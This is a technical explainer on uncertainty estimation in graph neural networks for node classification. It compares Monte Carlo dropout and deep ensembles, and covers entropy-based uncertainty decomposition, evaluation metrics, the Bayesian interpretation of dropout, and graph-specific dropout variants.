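# Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles as uncertainty baselines for graph neural networks

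## Node classification and the measurement of predictive uncertainty

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network for graphs, which are sets of items (nodes) connected by links (edges). It computes a representation of each node from the features of that node and its neighbours. GNNs are commonly used for node classification, in which some nodes have class labels and the network predicts the classes of the rest. The nodes might be scientific papers, with citations as edges and research fields as classes, or products in an online shop, with edges between products that customers often buy together.

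People who act on a model's node classifications need to know which ones to trust. Two methods that work with almost any neural network estimate the uncertainty of a prediction by comparing several predictions for the same node. Monte Carlo dropout runs one trained network several times, switching off some of its units at random each time. A deep ensemble trains several networks of the same design from different random starting points. Researchers who propose a new uncertainty method for graphs usually compare it with one or both of these, and often with evidential methods, which output a distribution over class probabilities in a single run.

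### From a graph to class probabilities

An attributed graph with N nodes consists of two matrices. The adjacency matrix A has a 1 in row i and column j if an edge joins nodes i and j, and a 0 otherwise. The feature matrix X has one row per node. In Cora, a small citation network used in many experiments, each row has 1,433 entries that describe the words in a paper.

Most popular GNNs work by message passing. In each layer, every node aggregates its neighbours' current representations with an operation that ignores their order, such as a sum, and combines the result with its own representation. After one layer, a node's representation depends on its direct neighbours, and after two layers, on its neighbours' neighbours as well.

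The standard simple case is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced. With two layers it is

Z = softmax( Â · ReLU( Â X W₀ ) · W₁ )

The learned matrix W₀ turns each node's features into a hidden vector. Multiplying by Â replaces that vector with a weighted sum over the node and its neighbours, and ReLU sets negative entries to zero. A second learned matrix, W₁, turns the hidden vector into one score per class, and multiplying by Â again takes a weighted sum of these scores over the node and its neighbours. Softmax exponentiates each node's scores and divides the results by their sum, so each row of Z holds one node's class probabilities.

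The mixing weights in Â depend only on the graph and stay fixed while training adjusts W₀ and W₁. Kipf and Welling give every node an extra edge to itself. Let dᵢ be the number of edges at node i, including this one. Then Âᵢⱼ = 1/√(dᵢdⱼ) if nodes i and j share an edge, and 0 otherwise. A node with three neighbours has d = 4, so its own vector gets weight 1/4. A neighbour with no other connections (d = 2) gets weight 0.35, and a neighbour with fifteen neighbours (d = 16) gets 0.125.

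Training is semi-supervised, meaning that it uses both labelled and unlabelled nodes. On Cora, which has 2,708 papers in seven classes, Kipf and Welling trained on the features of every paper but only 20 labels per class, 140 in all. At each step the network computes predictions for the whole graph, but the loss counts errors only on the labelled nodes. The features of unlabelled nodes, including the test nodes, therefore contribute to the representations of their labelled neighbours during training. Researchers call this setting transductive. It differs from ordinary image classification, where the test images play no part in training.

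Using the graph can greatly improve classification accuracy. In *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), a two-layer GCN reached 79.8% accuracy, compared with 55.9% for a two-layer network without the graph.

Much of that gain rests on homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a class. If most of a paper's neighbours belong to its own field, mixing their features averages out the oddities of any single paper. Under heterophily, the opposite tendency, mixing blends features from different classes. *Uncertainty Estimation for Heterophilic Graphs Through the Lens of Information Theory* (Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) found that most uncertainty methods for graphs depend on homophily and get worse without it. Accuracy does not necessarily fall as well, so good accuracy on a heterophilic graph is not evidence of good uncertainty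 estimates. The study cites a 2023 benchmark by Platonov and colleagues, in which GCNs with a few standard additions, such as residual connections, often beat architectures designed for heterophilic graphs.

### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

Suppose a GCN classifies the papers in a citation graph into two fields and assigns one paper the probabilities (0.6, 0.4). The paper may sit on the border between the fields, with six out of ten papers like it belonging to the first. More training labels would not remove this uncertainty. Alternatively, hardly any labelled paper may resemble it, and the 0.6 may be an accident of how this particular network extrapolates. In that case, a second network trained on the same labels from different initial weights might have output (0.2, 0.8).

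Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. A single softmax output cannot separate them. It describes how uncertain the class is but, as Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, treats the class probabilities as if they were known exactly. The survey *Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds that softmax outputs can convey false confidence when test data differ from the training data.

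Having several predictions for the same node makes a split possible. Write pₘ for the class probabilities in prediction m, where m runs from 1 to M, and p̄ for their average. The measure of spread is the entropy, H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, where k runs over the classes. It is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the maximum for two classes is log 2, or 0.693 nats. The three quantities are then

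total = H(p̄)

aleatoric = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

epistemic = total − aleatoric

*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) derives this decomposition for networks with a probability distribution over their weights. The epistemic term is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is how much learning the node's true label would reveal, on average, about which weights are right. It also equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the individual predictions from p̄, so it measures how much the predictions disagree and is zero only when they are all the same. *Rethinking Epistemic Uncertainty in Node Classification through Information Growth* (Meneghini, Ferrini and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formulas to each node. The formulas work for both baselines, with the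 M predictions coming from either the members of an ensemble or repeated dropout runs.

Three predictions for one node might be (0.9, 0.1), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7). Their average is (0.6, 0.4), and its entropy, 0.673 nats, is the total uncertainty. The individual entropies are 0.325, 0.673 and 0.611, and their mean, 0.536, is the aleatoric part. The remaining 0.137 is epistemic. If all three predictions had been (0.6, 0.4), the total would still be 0.673, but all of it would be aleatoric. If three networks assigned probability 1 to the first class and two assigned probability 1 to the second, the average would again be (0.6, 0.4), but the total would be entirely epistemic.

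| Probability of the first class in each prediction | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.673 | 0.536 | 0.137 | 0.06 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.673 | 0 | 0.673 | 0.24 |

The last column shows the variance of the class probabilities, the other common measure of disagreement. It is the average squared distance of the individual probabilities from their mean, calculated for each class and then averaged over the classes. In the top row the distances for the first class are 0.3, 0 and −0.3, which gives 0.06, and the second class gives the same. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) showed that this rather ad hoc score tends to behave like mutual information because, when summed over the classes, it is the leading term in a series expansion of mutual information.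 Here the sum is 0.12, and the exact mutual information is 0.137. Hofman and colleagues derive the variance from a decomposition based on a loss function. The logarithmic loss leads to the entropy formulas, and the squared-error (Brier) loss leads to a split whose epistemic part is the summed variance.

Variance and mutual information can rank nodes differently. The predictions (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55) have a variance of 0.0025, and so do (0.99, 0.01) and (0.89, 0.11). But the mutual information is about 0.005 nats for the first pair and 0.026 for the second, about five times as much, because entropy is more sensitive to changes in small probabilities. The choice of measure can therefore matter on a graph where most predictions are confident.

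Entropy is never negative, so the epistemic part of the decomposition cannot exceed the total. Smith and Gal note that a confident average prediction therefore rules out large disagreement between networks. If every network assigns the same wrong class a probability near 1, both parts are close to zero and the decomposition does not reveal the error. The names "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are also somewhat generous, since they refer to estimates computed from the predictions a method supplies, and whether the epistemic estimate shrinks as data grow should be tested rather than assumed.

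### Detecting errors and unfamiliar nodes

Node classification datasets usually give each node one class label but don't record how uncertain a good predictor should be, so researchers evaluate uncertainty scores indirectly, by how useful they are for some task. Wang and colleagues found no consensus on a single metric.

Misclassification detection is the task closest to everyday use. The network labels the test nodes, the experimenter ranks them by uncertainty, and a good uncertainty score puts the wrong predictions near the top. The usual summary is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For this task, it equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. With 5 errors and 10 correct predictions there are 50 pairs to compare, and if the error has the higher score in 40 of them,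 the AUROC is 80%. A score that doesn't distinguish errors from correct predictions gets about 50%, and a value below 50% means that errors tend to get lower uncertainty scores than correct predictions.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every epistemic estimate by a thousand leaves it unchanged. It can therefore be high even when disagreement is tiny in absolute terms. In misclassification detection, each network is evaluated on its own errors, so a weak network with many obvious mistakes can get a higher AUROC than a strong one with a few subtle mistakes. Papers that report the AUROC for this task should therefore also report accuracy.

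Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tests whether an uncertainty score can identify nodes unlike those the network trained on, rather than misclassified nodes. *Graph Posterior Network* (Stadler, Charpentier and colleagues, 2021) set up two versions of this test that later work on node classification has largely kept. In the left-out-class version, all labels of certain classes are removed from training, but the nodes stay in the graph. The network can only assign these nodes to wrong classes, so a good uncertainty score should be high for them. The nodes are only partly unfamiliar, because the setting is transductive and their features and edges were present during training. Under homophily, they also tend to link to one another, so whole neighbourhoods stand out rather than single nodes.

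In the feature-perturbation test, the experimenters replace the features of selected nodes with random numbers. Bernoulli noise sets each entry to 0 or 1 with equal probability, which keeps the values within the range of ordinary word features. Gaussian noise produces negative and fractional values that no real paper has. In both cases, if a perturbed node has normal neighbours, message passing may let the model recover the node's class from their features. Low uncertainty about the class is then reasonable, even though the test counts it as a failure to detect the perturbation.

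Results for a GCN with Monte Carlo dropout on CoraML, another citation network, differed widely between versions of the test. With left-out classes, Stadler and colleagues measured an AUROC of 81.3% for the aleatoric score and 71.7% for the epistemic score. Under Bernoulli noise, these dropped to 62.1% and 50.4%, though the network still classified 77.8% of the perturbed nodes correctly. Under Gaussian noise, accuracy on the perturbed nodes was only 18.3%. The epistemic score had an AUROC of 71.1%, but the aleatoric score's was 40.5%, which is worse than chance and means the network tended to be more confident about noise than about real papers. These 2021 results cover one dataset, but the pattern has partly held up. In 2026, Meneghini and colleagues tested evidential networks on the citation network PubMed and found that aleatoric or total uncertainty typically did best on left-out classes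 and Bernoulli noise, and epistemic uncertainty on Gaussian noise.

### Scoring the probabilities themselves

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) and expected calibration error (ECE) do not involve a ranking. They compare the predicted probabilities with the true labels.

NLL is the average of −log p over the test nodes, where p is the probability that the network gave to the true class. A node contributes 0.51 if its true class had probability 0.6, 0.92 if it had probability 0.4, and 4.6 if it had probability 0.01, so confident errors dominate the average. NLL is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that only the true class probabilities minimise it in expectation. But Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) stress in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* that a method can lower its NLL simply by predicting the class better, without improving its uncertainty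 estimates.

ECE measures calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. Of 100 predictions made with 70% confidence, about 70 should be right. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of all n predictions:

ECE = Σⱼ (nⱼ/n) · |accuracyⱼ − confidenceⱼ|

The absolute difference between confidence and accuracy does not show whether a model is over-confident or under-confident. Wang and colleagues report that GNNs tend to be under-confident, with confidence below their accuracy.

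A useless model can easily have a low ECE. On the citation network CiteSeer, Vieira and colleagues tested a trivial baseline that outputs the same probabilities for every node. Its accuracy was 7.7% and its ECE was 0.069. A GCN with 71.0% accuracy had an ECE of 0.142, about twice as high. NLL ranked the GCN (0.929) ahead of the baseline (1.792), as it should. *Are Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?* (Teixeira, Jalaian and Ribeiro, 2019) reports an earlier case, a GCN trained with Monte Carlo dropout on the social network Friendster. Its accuracy was 35%, compared with 25% for guessing. After a standard recalibration its ECE was only 4.3%, because near-random predictions with low confidence are calibrated almost automatically. Among predictions with more than 50% confidence, which are the ones somebody might act on, the calibration error was 17.1%.

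NLL and ECE also depend only on the averaged probabilities p̄, so they cannot measure disagreement between the predictions of either baseline. All three rows of the table above have the same average, (0.6, 0.4), and therefore the same NLL and ECE, even though the predictions agree completely in one row and disagreement accounts for all the uncertainty in another. A better NLL cannot by itself show that disagreement is informative. Showing this requires a test that uses the epistemic score directly, such as OOD detection.

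### Why the tests disagree

A paper halfway between two fields that are both well represented among the labels has high total uncertainty, and the network may well misclassify it, but the paper is not unfamiliar. A paper from a left-out class, by contrast, can cite only papers from one known field. A GCN will probably assign it to that field with confidence, and so will every other GCN trained on the same graph. A score that ranks the borderline paper above the unfamiliar one is right for misclassification detection but wrong for OOD detection.

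*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) derives the ideal uncertainty score for each of three tasks. For OOD detection, it is the input's density under the unfamiliar distribution divided by its density under the training distribution, which does not depend on class labels. For selective prediction, which is closely related to misclassification detection and has the model abstain on its most uncertain inputs, the ideal score is the expected error, including both its aleatoric and epistemic parts. The epistemic part alone is ideal for the third task, finding the inputs where the model's error most exceeds that of the best possible predictor. Measuring this excess error requires the true class probabilities, so the experiments used images that many people had labelled. Across fourteen methods on one such dataset, the ranking by excess error was almost unrelated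 to the ranking by OOD detection (rank correlations of 0.18 and 0.04 for the two kinds of OOD image) but closely matched the ranking by selective prediction (0.96).

Those are image classifiers, and nobody has shown that the same correlations hold on graphs. But the argument about ideal scores does not depend on the kind of data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) similarly concludes that a classifier's uncertainty concerns which class an input belongs to, not whether the input belongs to the training distribution. It adds that epistemic uncertainty becomes less useful for OOD detection as the amount of ordinary training data grows.

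OOD detection is still a useful task, and disagreement often helps with it. In the image benchmark of *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty methods, deep ensembles clearly beat a single network at detecting images far from the training distribution, but showed no such advantage in selective prediction. Hofman and colleagues, also working with images, found that mutual information was the best score for OOD detection. Results on graphs are less consistent. For an ensemble of GCNs detecting left-out classes, Stadler and colleagues measured 81.9% with the aleatoric score and 74.2% with the epistemic score on CoraML, but 82.7% and 88.5% on a network of co-purchased Amazon products. *Credal Graph Neural Networks* (2025) likewise reports that the best type of uncertainty for this task depends heavily on the dataset.

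The most extreme case is in the PubMed experiments of Meneghini and colleagues. One of their evidential networks, which also uses dropout, produced an epistemic score that perfectly separated nodes with Gaussian noise from ordinary nodes (AUROC 100%) and an aleatoric score that ranked them almost perfectly in reverse (0.1%). On left-out classes in the same graph, the epistemic score's AUROC was 50.0%, which is chance level.

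## Monte Carlo dropout on a graph network

Dropout was introduced to reduce overfitting. During training, it sets randomly chosen units to zero so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. Monte Carlo dropout continues to do this at prediction time. Wang and colleagues observe that most GNNs with random weights rely on this method. That may be partly because it needs no extra parameters or second network.

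### The algorithm

Let p be the dropout rate. In the usual implementation, dropout multiplies each entry of a matrix by 0 with probability p and by 1/(1 − p) otherwise, which leaves the expected value unchanged. With p = 0.5, the hidden vector (2, 1, 0, 3) might become (4, 0, 0, 6) in one pass and (0, 2, 0, 6) in the next. A two-layer GCN with dropout before both weight matrices is

Z = softmax( Â · drop( ReLU( Â · drop(X) · W₀ ) ) · W₁ )

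The procedure has five steps.

1. Train the network. At each step, draw new random masks, compute predictions for the whole graph, and adjust W₀ and W₁ to reduce the loss on the labelled nodes. The loss includes weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights.
2. Freeze the weights but leave dropout on.
3. Run S forward passes over the whole graph, with new masks each time. Every pass produces one row of class probabilities for every node.
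4. For each node, average its S rows to get p̄. The largest entry gives the predicted class.
5. For each node, compute total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty from p̄ and the S rows, using the entropy formulas above.

*Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used a dropout rate of p = 0.5 and S = 100 forward passes for its dropout GCN. Training takes the same compute as for any network with dropout. Prediction takes S times the compute of a single pass, although the passes can run in parallel.

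The average in step 4 has to be the arithmetic mean. Some people who use dropout take a geometric mean because it is closer to what the training loss averages, but total minus aleatoric uncertainty is then no longer the mutual information. Most people who train with dropout switch it off for prediction and run a single deterministic pass instead of averaging.

### The variational argument

Any random noise would make the passes disagree, so treating dropout noise as a measure of what the network does not know needs a justification. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015), which appeared at a conference in 2016, provides one. Its derivation concerns deep Gaussian processes, a family of probability distributions over functions. A companion paper, *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015), restates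 the derivation for networks with random weights and softmax outputs, the version that suits node classification.

A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior p(ω), a probability distribution over all the weights ω before any training. The labels turn it into a posterior p(ω | X, Y), which favours weights that explain them. To predict the class y* of a new input x*, one averages over the posterior:

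p(y* | x*, X, Y) = ∫ p(y* | x*, ω) p(ω | X, Y) dω

For a neural network, this posterior is too complicated to compute. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution q(ω) and adjusts q to match the posterior as closely as possible.

The argument's opening premise is that dropout already defines such a q. Suppose a layer multiplies a feature vector h by a learned matrix M. Setting the third feature to zero has exactly the same effect as setting the third row of M to zero. If z is the random mask, then

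(h ⊙ z) M = h (diag(z) M)

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Each mask therefore selects one weight matrix, diag(z)M, and the random choice of mask gives a distribution over weight matrices. (The rescaling by 1/(1 − p) only changes M by a constant.)

Next comes the measure of closeness. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between q and the posterior equals the following expression plus a constant, so minimising one minimises the other:

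−Σₙ ∫ q(ω) log p(yₙ | xₙ, ω) dω + KL( q(ω) ‖ p(ω) )

The sum runs over the N labelled examples and is small when the weights in q fit the labels. The second term keeps q near the prior.

Two approximations then turn this into the loss that people already use. Gal and Ghahramani estimate each integral from a single draw ω̂ₙ, which amounts to one random dropout mask, and they approximate the KL term by a sum of squared weights. Dividing by N gives

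loss = −(1/N) Σₙ log p(yₙ | xₙ, ω̂ₙ) + λ Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ‖²

where i runs over the layers and λ = (1 − p) l² / (2N). The number l describes the prior, whose standard deviation is 1/l. So ordinary training with dropout and weight decay approximately minimises the divergence of q from a Bayesian posterior. To predict, one puts q in place of the posterior in the integral above and averages over S draws, and those draws are the forward passes.

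If λ and p are held fixed, the formula for λ makes the prior depend on the number of labelled nodes, although a prior is not supposed to depend on the amount of data. With 140 labelled nodes, p = 0.5 and λ = 0.0005, which are ordinary values for Cora, l² is 0.28 and the prior has a standard deviation of about 1.9. With ten times as many labels and the same λ and p, the implied standard deviation falls to 0.6.

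The argument also applies only to weight matrices whose inputs go through dropout. Convolutional networks at the time commonly used dropout only near the end, and Gal and Ghahramani describe this as integrating over the weights of those last layers alone. Likewise, a GCN that applies dropout to hidden units but not input features has a distribution over W₁ but only a point estimate of W₀.

### Objections to the Bayesian reading

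Critics generally accept the algebra but object that q approximates the posterior poorly, or that the same loss follows from a model whose weights are not random in the Bayesian sense.

In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) point out that the approximate posterior q puts all its probability on a finite set of weight settings, one for each possible mask. They fitted a regression model with ten weights to noisy data from a model of the same form, for which the exact posterior has a formula. Dropout gave 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible functions. None was the true one, so q gave the true weights zero probability, and the divergence of the exact posterior from q was infinite. The divergence was 3.2 when q was instead a normal distribution that ignores correlations between weights.

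*A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) replaces each point in q with a narrow normal distribution, so that every weight setting has some probability density instead of zero. This is a technical repair, since the width is small and fixed in advance. But excluding the true weight setting doesn't necessarily make a method less useful. A deep ensemble is also a finite set of weight settings that almost certainly excludes the true one, and its average can still be a good prediction.

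The positions of the points are a more serious problem. Le Folgoc and colleagues note that they all follow from the single learned matrix M. One point is M itself, and the others are copies of M with some entries set to zero. Training can change M but not this pattern, so q has many peaks even when the true posterior has only one. The variety among dropout passes therefore comes partly from the design of dropout and is not evidence that the data support several explanations.

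*Pushing the bounds of dropout* (Melis, Blundell and colleagues, 2018) recounts a related objection that Ian Osband raised in 2016. A posterior should concentrate as data accumulate, and Osband argued that the dropout distribution does not. A weight that equals m with probability 1 − p and zero otherwise has variance p(1 − p)m², an expression that does not include the number of labels. Gal, Hron and Kendall replied in 2017 with a method that learns p from the data. Even with a fixed p, the predictions may come to agree if training finds weights for which losing a few units makes little difference, but the derivation does not ensure this.

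Both critical papers also give another account of dropout training, in which the random masks are part of the model and training finds a single best estimate of M. Le Folgoc and colleagues observe that the masks are then sampled from their prior, which is never updated with the data. Melis and colleagues show that the dropout objective is a lower bound on the objectives of a family of models with the same weights. One member averages the passes arithmetically, another averages them geometrically, and a third is the deterministic network with dropout switched off. The bound is tightest for the deterministic network, so they regard it as the model dropout trains, rather than as a quick approximation to the average.

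Their experiments with language models suggest why averaging can still help. On a standard text dataset, the deterministic network had a test perplexity of 58.6 and the average over dropout passes had 56.5. (Perplexity is the exponential of the negative log-likelihood per word, so lower is better.) They then divided the scores by a constant before the softmax, which can make the probabilities either more or less even. With the best constant for each method, the deterministic network had 56.0 and the average had 56.3. The benefit of averaging had come from smoother probabilities, which a single network can produce with less computation. A better NLL for Monte Carlo dropout on a graph could have the same cause, so a fair comparison would make this adjustment for the single GCN too.

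It seems fair to describe Monte Carlo dropout as variational inference with a very restricted approximate posterior q. This is a reason to try it, but it does not guarantee that disagreement between forward passes tracks the true epistemic uncertainty.

### One mask for the graph, or one for each node

A further difficulty on graphs is that standard dropout code does not sample weights the way the derivation assumes. The derivation zeroes rows of a weight matrix, and a GCN uses the same weight matrix for every node, so one weight sample requires one mask shared by all nodes. If that mask removes the word "neural" from the input features, every paper in Cora loses it. But the standard dropout function, given a matrix with one row per node, draws a separate zero or one for every entry, so one paper can lose "neural" while its neighbour loses "protein".

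Both versions appear in the literature. The derivation in the appendix to Zhao and colleagues has one random weight matrix per layer, which corresponds to a shared mask. Hasanzadeh, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Graph Neural Networks with Adaptive Connection Sampling*, define dropout in a GNN with a mask that has the same dimensions as the matrix of node representations, so each node has its own. With separate masks, the input to node i in the next layer, before the nonlinearity, is

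Σⱼ Âᵢⱼ hⱼ diag(zⱼ) M

Node j's message passes through the weight sample diag(zⱼ)M, and another neighbour's message passes through a different one. The sum mixes them.

Gal and Ghahramani draw a new dropout mask for each input. This is valid for independent images because each label depends on one input and each integral in the objective needs only one draw. In a GCN, the prediction for a labelled node also depends on its neighbours and their neighbours. If these nodes all have different masks, the prediction generally isn't the output of any single network in q.

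There are two ways to make the theory and the code agree. The first is to share the mask across nodes, so that each pass over a graph uses a single network sampled from q. Gal and Ghahramani do the equivalent for recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step, by drawing one mask per sequence and reusing it at each step. The second is to change the model so that every node has its own random copy of the weight matrix, with the same M behind all the copies. The paper on convolutional networks does this for image patches, with a separate mask for each. Melis and colleagues worked out the equivalent for sequences and found that the KL term becomes a sum of identical terms, which weight decay can still approximate. Dropout with separate masks is therefore variational inference too, just as it is with a shared mask. But separate masks represent a stranger kind of uncertainty, because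 a GCN applies one matrix everywhere and we are usually uncertain about what that matrix should be.

The choice between shared and separate masks also affects the size of the disagreement. Suppose a node takes an equally weighted average of n representations, including its own, and a hidden feature equals 1 in all of them. With a shared mask, the average is either 0 or 1/(1 − p), and its variance is p/(1 − p), or 1 when p = 0.5. With separate masks, the noise partly cancels and the variance is n times smaller, so at p = 0.5 it is 0.25 for n = 4 and 0.01 for n = 100. Well-connected nodes would then show less disagreement simply because they have more neighbours, whether or not the training labels are informative about them.

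This example is idealised, but in the last layer of any GCN, separate masks cannot give the class scores more variance than a shared mask if the first layer's output is held fixed. This is because the hidden features after ReLU and the weights in Â are never negative. A shared mask also preserves correlations between predictions. If a whole cluster of papers depends on one hidden unit, a shared mask removes that unit for all of them in the same pass, so comparing passes can show that the cluster's labels are likely to be right or wrong together.

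The experiments that compare the two kinds of mask come from language processing. Melis and colleagues found shared masks slightly better, with test perplexities of 56.0 against 56.9 for a large recurrent network and 57.5 against 58.6 for a small one. They say Gal and Ghahramani had earlier reported an advantage of about 15 points, so careful tuning removed most of the gap. *Recurrent Dropout without Memory Loss* (2016) also found similar results for masks drawn at each step and once per sequence, which its authors had not expected. These results measure how well the networks predict text, so they give no reason to expect that the choice matters as little for the epistemic scores of a GCN, and the variance calculation suggests that it matters more. Researchers who use Monte Carlo dropout on graphs should say which version they ran.

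### Dropping edges and individual connections

In a graph network, dropout can remove connections between nodes as well as features and hidden units. DropEdge, introduced by Rong and colleagues in 2019, applies the random mask to the adjacency matrix, so each pass uses a graph with some edges missing. Node sampling, from 2018, removes everything a node sends to its neighbours. Hasanzadeh and colleagues proposed Graph DropConnect, which includes these methods and ordinary dropout as special cases.

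The table compares them for a layer with N nodes, E edges, F input features and F′ output features.

| Method | What one random draw can remove | Draws per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout, shared mask | One feature, at every node | F |
| Dropout, separate masks | One feature, at one node | N × F |
| Node sampling | All features of one node | N |
| DropEdge | One edge, for all features | E |
| Graph DropConnect | One edge, for one pair of input and output features | E × F × F′ |

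Dropping input features gives a distribution over W₀, and the same operation on hidden units gives a distribution over W₁. With separate masks, a feature dropped at node j disappears from j's messages to all its neighbours, whereas Graph DropConnect can remove it from the message to one neighbour and leave it in the message to another. Full Graph DropConnect needs a very large number of random draws, so Hasanzadeh and colleagues let blocks of features share a mask, with one block in the first layer and two in each later layer.

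In their Bayesian interpretation, Hasanzadeh and colleagues move the mask from the message to the weights, as Gal and Ghahramani did, but separately for each edge. If zᵢⱼ is the mask on the message from node j to node i, that message passes through its own weight matrix, diag(zᵢⱼ)M. The random quantity is now a collection of matrices, one per edge and layer, that all share M. DropEdge is the case in which each zᵢⱼ is all ones or all zeros. The KL term again leads to weight decay, plus a term for the masks that matters only if the dropout rates are also learned, as in their main method.

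The derivation treats the degree-normalisation factor as a constant. This is accurate if one masks the normalised matrix, as in the paper's experiments, but not if one removes edges and then recomputes the degrees.

The objections to ordinary dropout also apply to this reading, because each edge's matrix still has only a few possible values, all of which come from M. The reading is also very permissive. Hasanzadeh and colleagues conclude that any GNN that samples neighbourhoods by random walks is an approximate Bayesian GNN, provided that one averages several random outputs. If so many procedures qualify, the label is weak evidence that the uncertainty estimates are good. With DropEdge, a node with no neighbours has no edges to lose, so if ordinary dropout is off, its prediction is identical in every pass and its estimated epistemic uncertainty is zero, even though a GCN has less information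 about such a node than about most others.

The reported uncertainty results are limited. Hasanzadeh and colleagues compared Graph DropConnect, with learned rates, to ordinary dropout in four-layer GCNs, using 20 passes and total uncertainty. They called predictions with uncertainty below a threshold "certain" and measured the share of all predictions that were either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain. Graph DropConnect did better at every threshold from half the maximum uncertainty to the maximum. But at the maximum every prediction counts as certain, so the measure equals accuracy, and the Graph DropConnect network was more accurate (82.2% against 78.2% on Cora, and 70.0% against 64.4% on CiteSeer). The comparison doesn't separate better uncertainty estimates from better classification, and it doesn't use disagreement between passes as a measure of uncertainty.

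Zhao and colleagues report misclassification detection with dropout and DropEdge combined. The epistemic score had an AUROC of 56.1% on Cora and 51.2% on CiteSeer, lower than the 66.7% and 60.8% for dropout alone. The total and aleatoric scores had the same AUROC to one decimal place, 76.6% on Cora and 71.1% on CiteSeer. This would be expected if the passes hardly disagreed, since total uncertainty is the aleatoric part plus the disagreement.

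### Why the passes may barely disagree

Zhao and colleagues found that the epistemic score of their dropout GCN was worse than its aleatoric score at detecting left-out classes on all six graphs they tried. They suggest this is because semi-supervised training uses the features of nodes from those classes as inputs throughout. This would make the network confident about those nodes, so its output would change little from one dropout mask to the next, and the epistemic uncertainty would be low where it should be high.

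They tested this idea on images. A network learned to classify handwritten digits from 50 labelled examples, and then had to judge 49,950 other images, half of them digits and half pictures of clothing. When it trained on the labelled images alone, average epistemic uncertainty was 0.140 for digits and 0.249 for clothing, which is the right order. When the unlabelled images also took part in training, the order reversed under all three semi-supervised methods they tried:

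| Training | Digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 0.140 | 0.249 |
| Virtual adversarial training | 0.116 | 0.049 |
| Mean teacher | 0.105 | 0.076 |
| Pseudo-labels | 0.041 | 0.020 |

The experiment shows that exposure to unlabelled data can spoil the epistemic score. It is weaker evidence about graphs, because these three methods directly train the network on its predictions for unlabelled images. Virtual adversarial training and mean teacher penalise predictions that change under small disturbances, and pseudo-labelling treats the network's predictions as correct labels. A standard GCN has no loss on unlabelled nodes, so they influence training only through the features they pass to labelled ones. In a two-layer GCN, a node more than two steps from every labelled node has no influence on training.

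The graph results don't show the same reversal either. The dropout GCN's epistemic AUROC for left-out classes ranged from 58.7% to 78.4%, so disagreement still tended to be higher on unfamiliar nodes than on familiar ones, though not reliably. Low disagreement on unfamiliar nodes also has other possible causes. If each node has a separate mask, averaging over neighbours would reduce disagreement even if the unlabelled features had no effect on training. Under homophily, an unfamiliar node's neighbours may also have features that all point to the same wrong class, so dropping some of them wouldn't change the prediction.

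Zhao and colleagues did not run the corresponding experiment on a graph, though it would not be hard to do. One could train the same GCN on the full graph and again with the left-out classes removed, restore those nodes at prediction time, and compare how much the dropout passes disagree in the two models. Repeating both runs with shared masks would show how much of the effect comes from averaging over neighbours.

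## Deep ensembles of graph networks and why their members agree

A dropout GCN's forward passes all use one set of trained weights and differ only in which entries are dropped. A deep ensemble instead trains several networks separately. Image classifiers trained this way disagree in useful ways. Wang and colleagues report that most GNN ensembles copy the method without adapting it to graphs. When Vieira and colleagues tested this practice, the members gave nearly the same predictions, and the ensemble added little to a single network.

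### The recipe and what it varies

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed deep ensembles in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks that needs few changes to ordinary training. The steps for a GCN are as follows.

1. Choose one architecture, one set of training settings and the number of members, M. The paper recommends M = 5 as a default.
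2. Draw M independent sets of random initial weights.
3. Train each network separately on all the labelled nodes, with a loss that is a proper scoring rule. The usual classification loss, NLL, qualifies.
4. Run each trained network once over the graph, with dropout off.
5. For each node, average the M rows of class probabilities to get p̄, and compute total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty from p̄ and the M rows.

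The paper also has an optional step, adversarial training, which adds copies of the training inputs shifted slightly in a direction that increases the loss. Training five members takes five times as much compute as training one network. Prediction takes five forward passes, compared with the 100 that Zhao and colleagues used for dropout.

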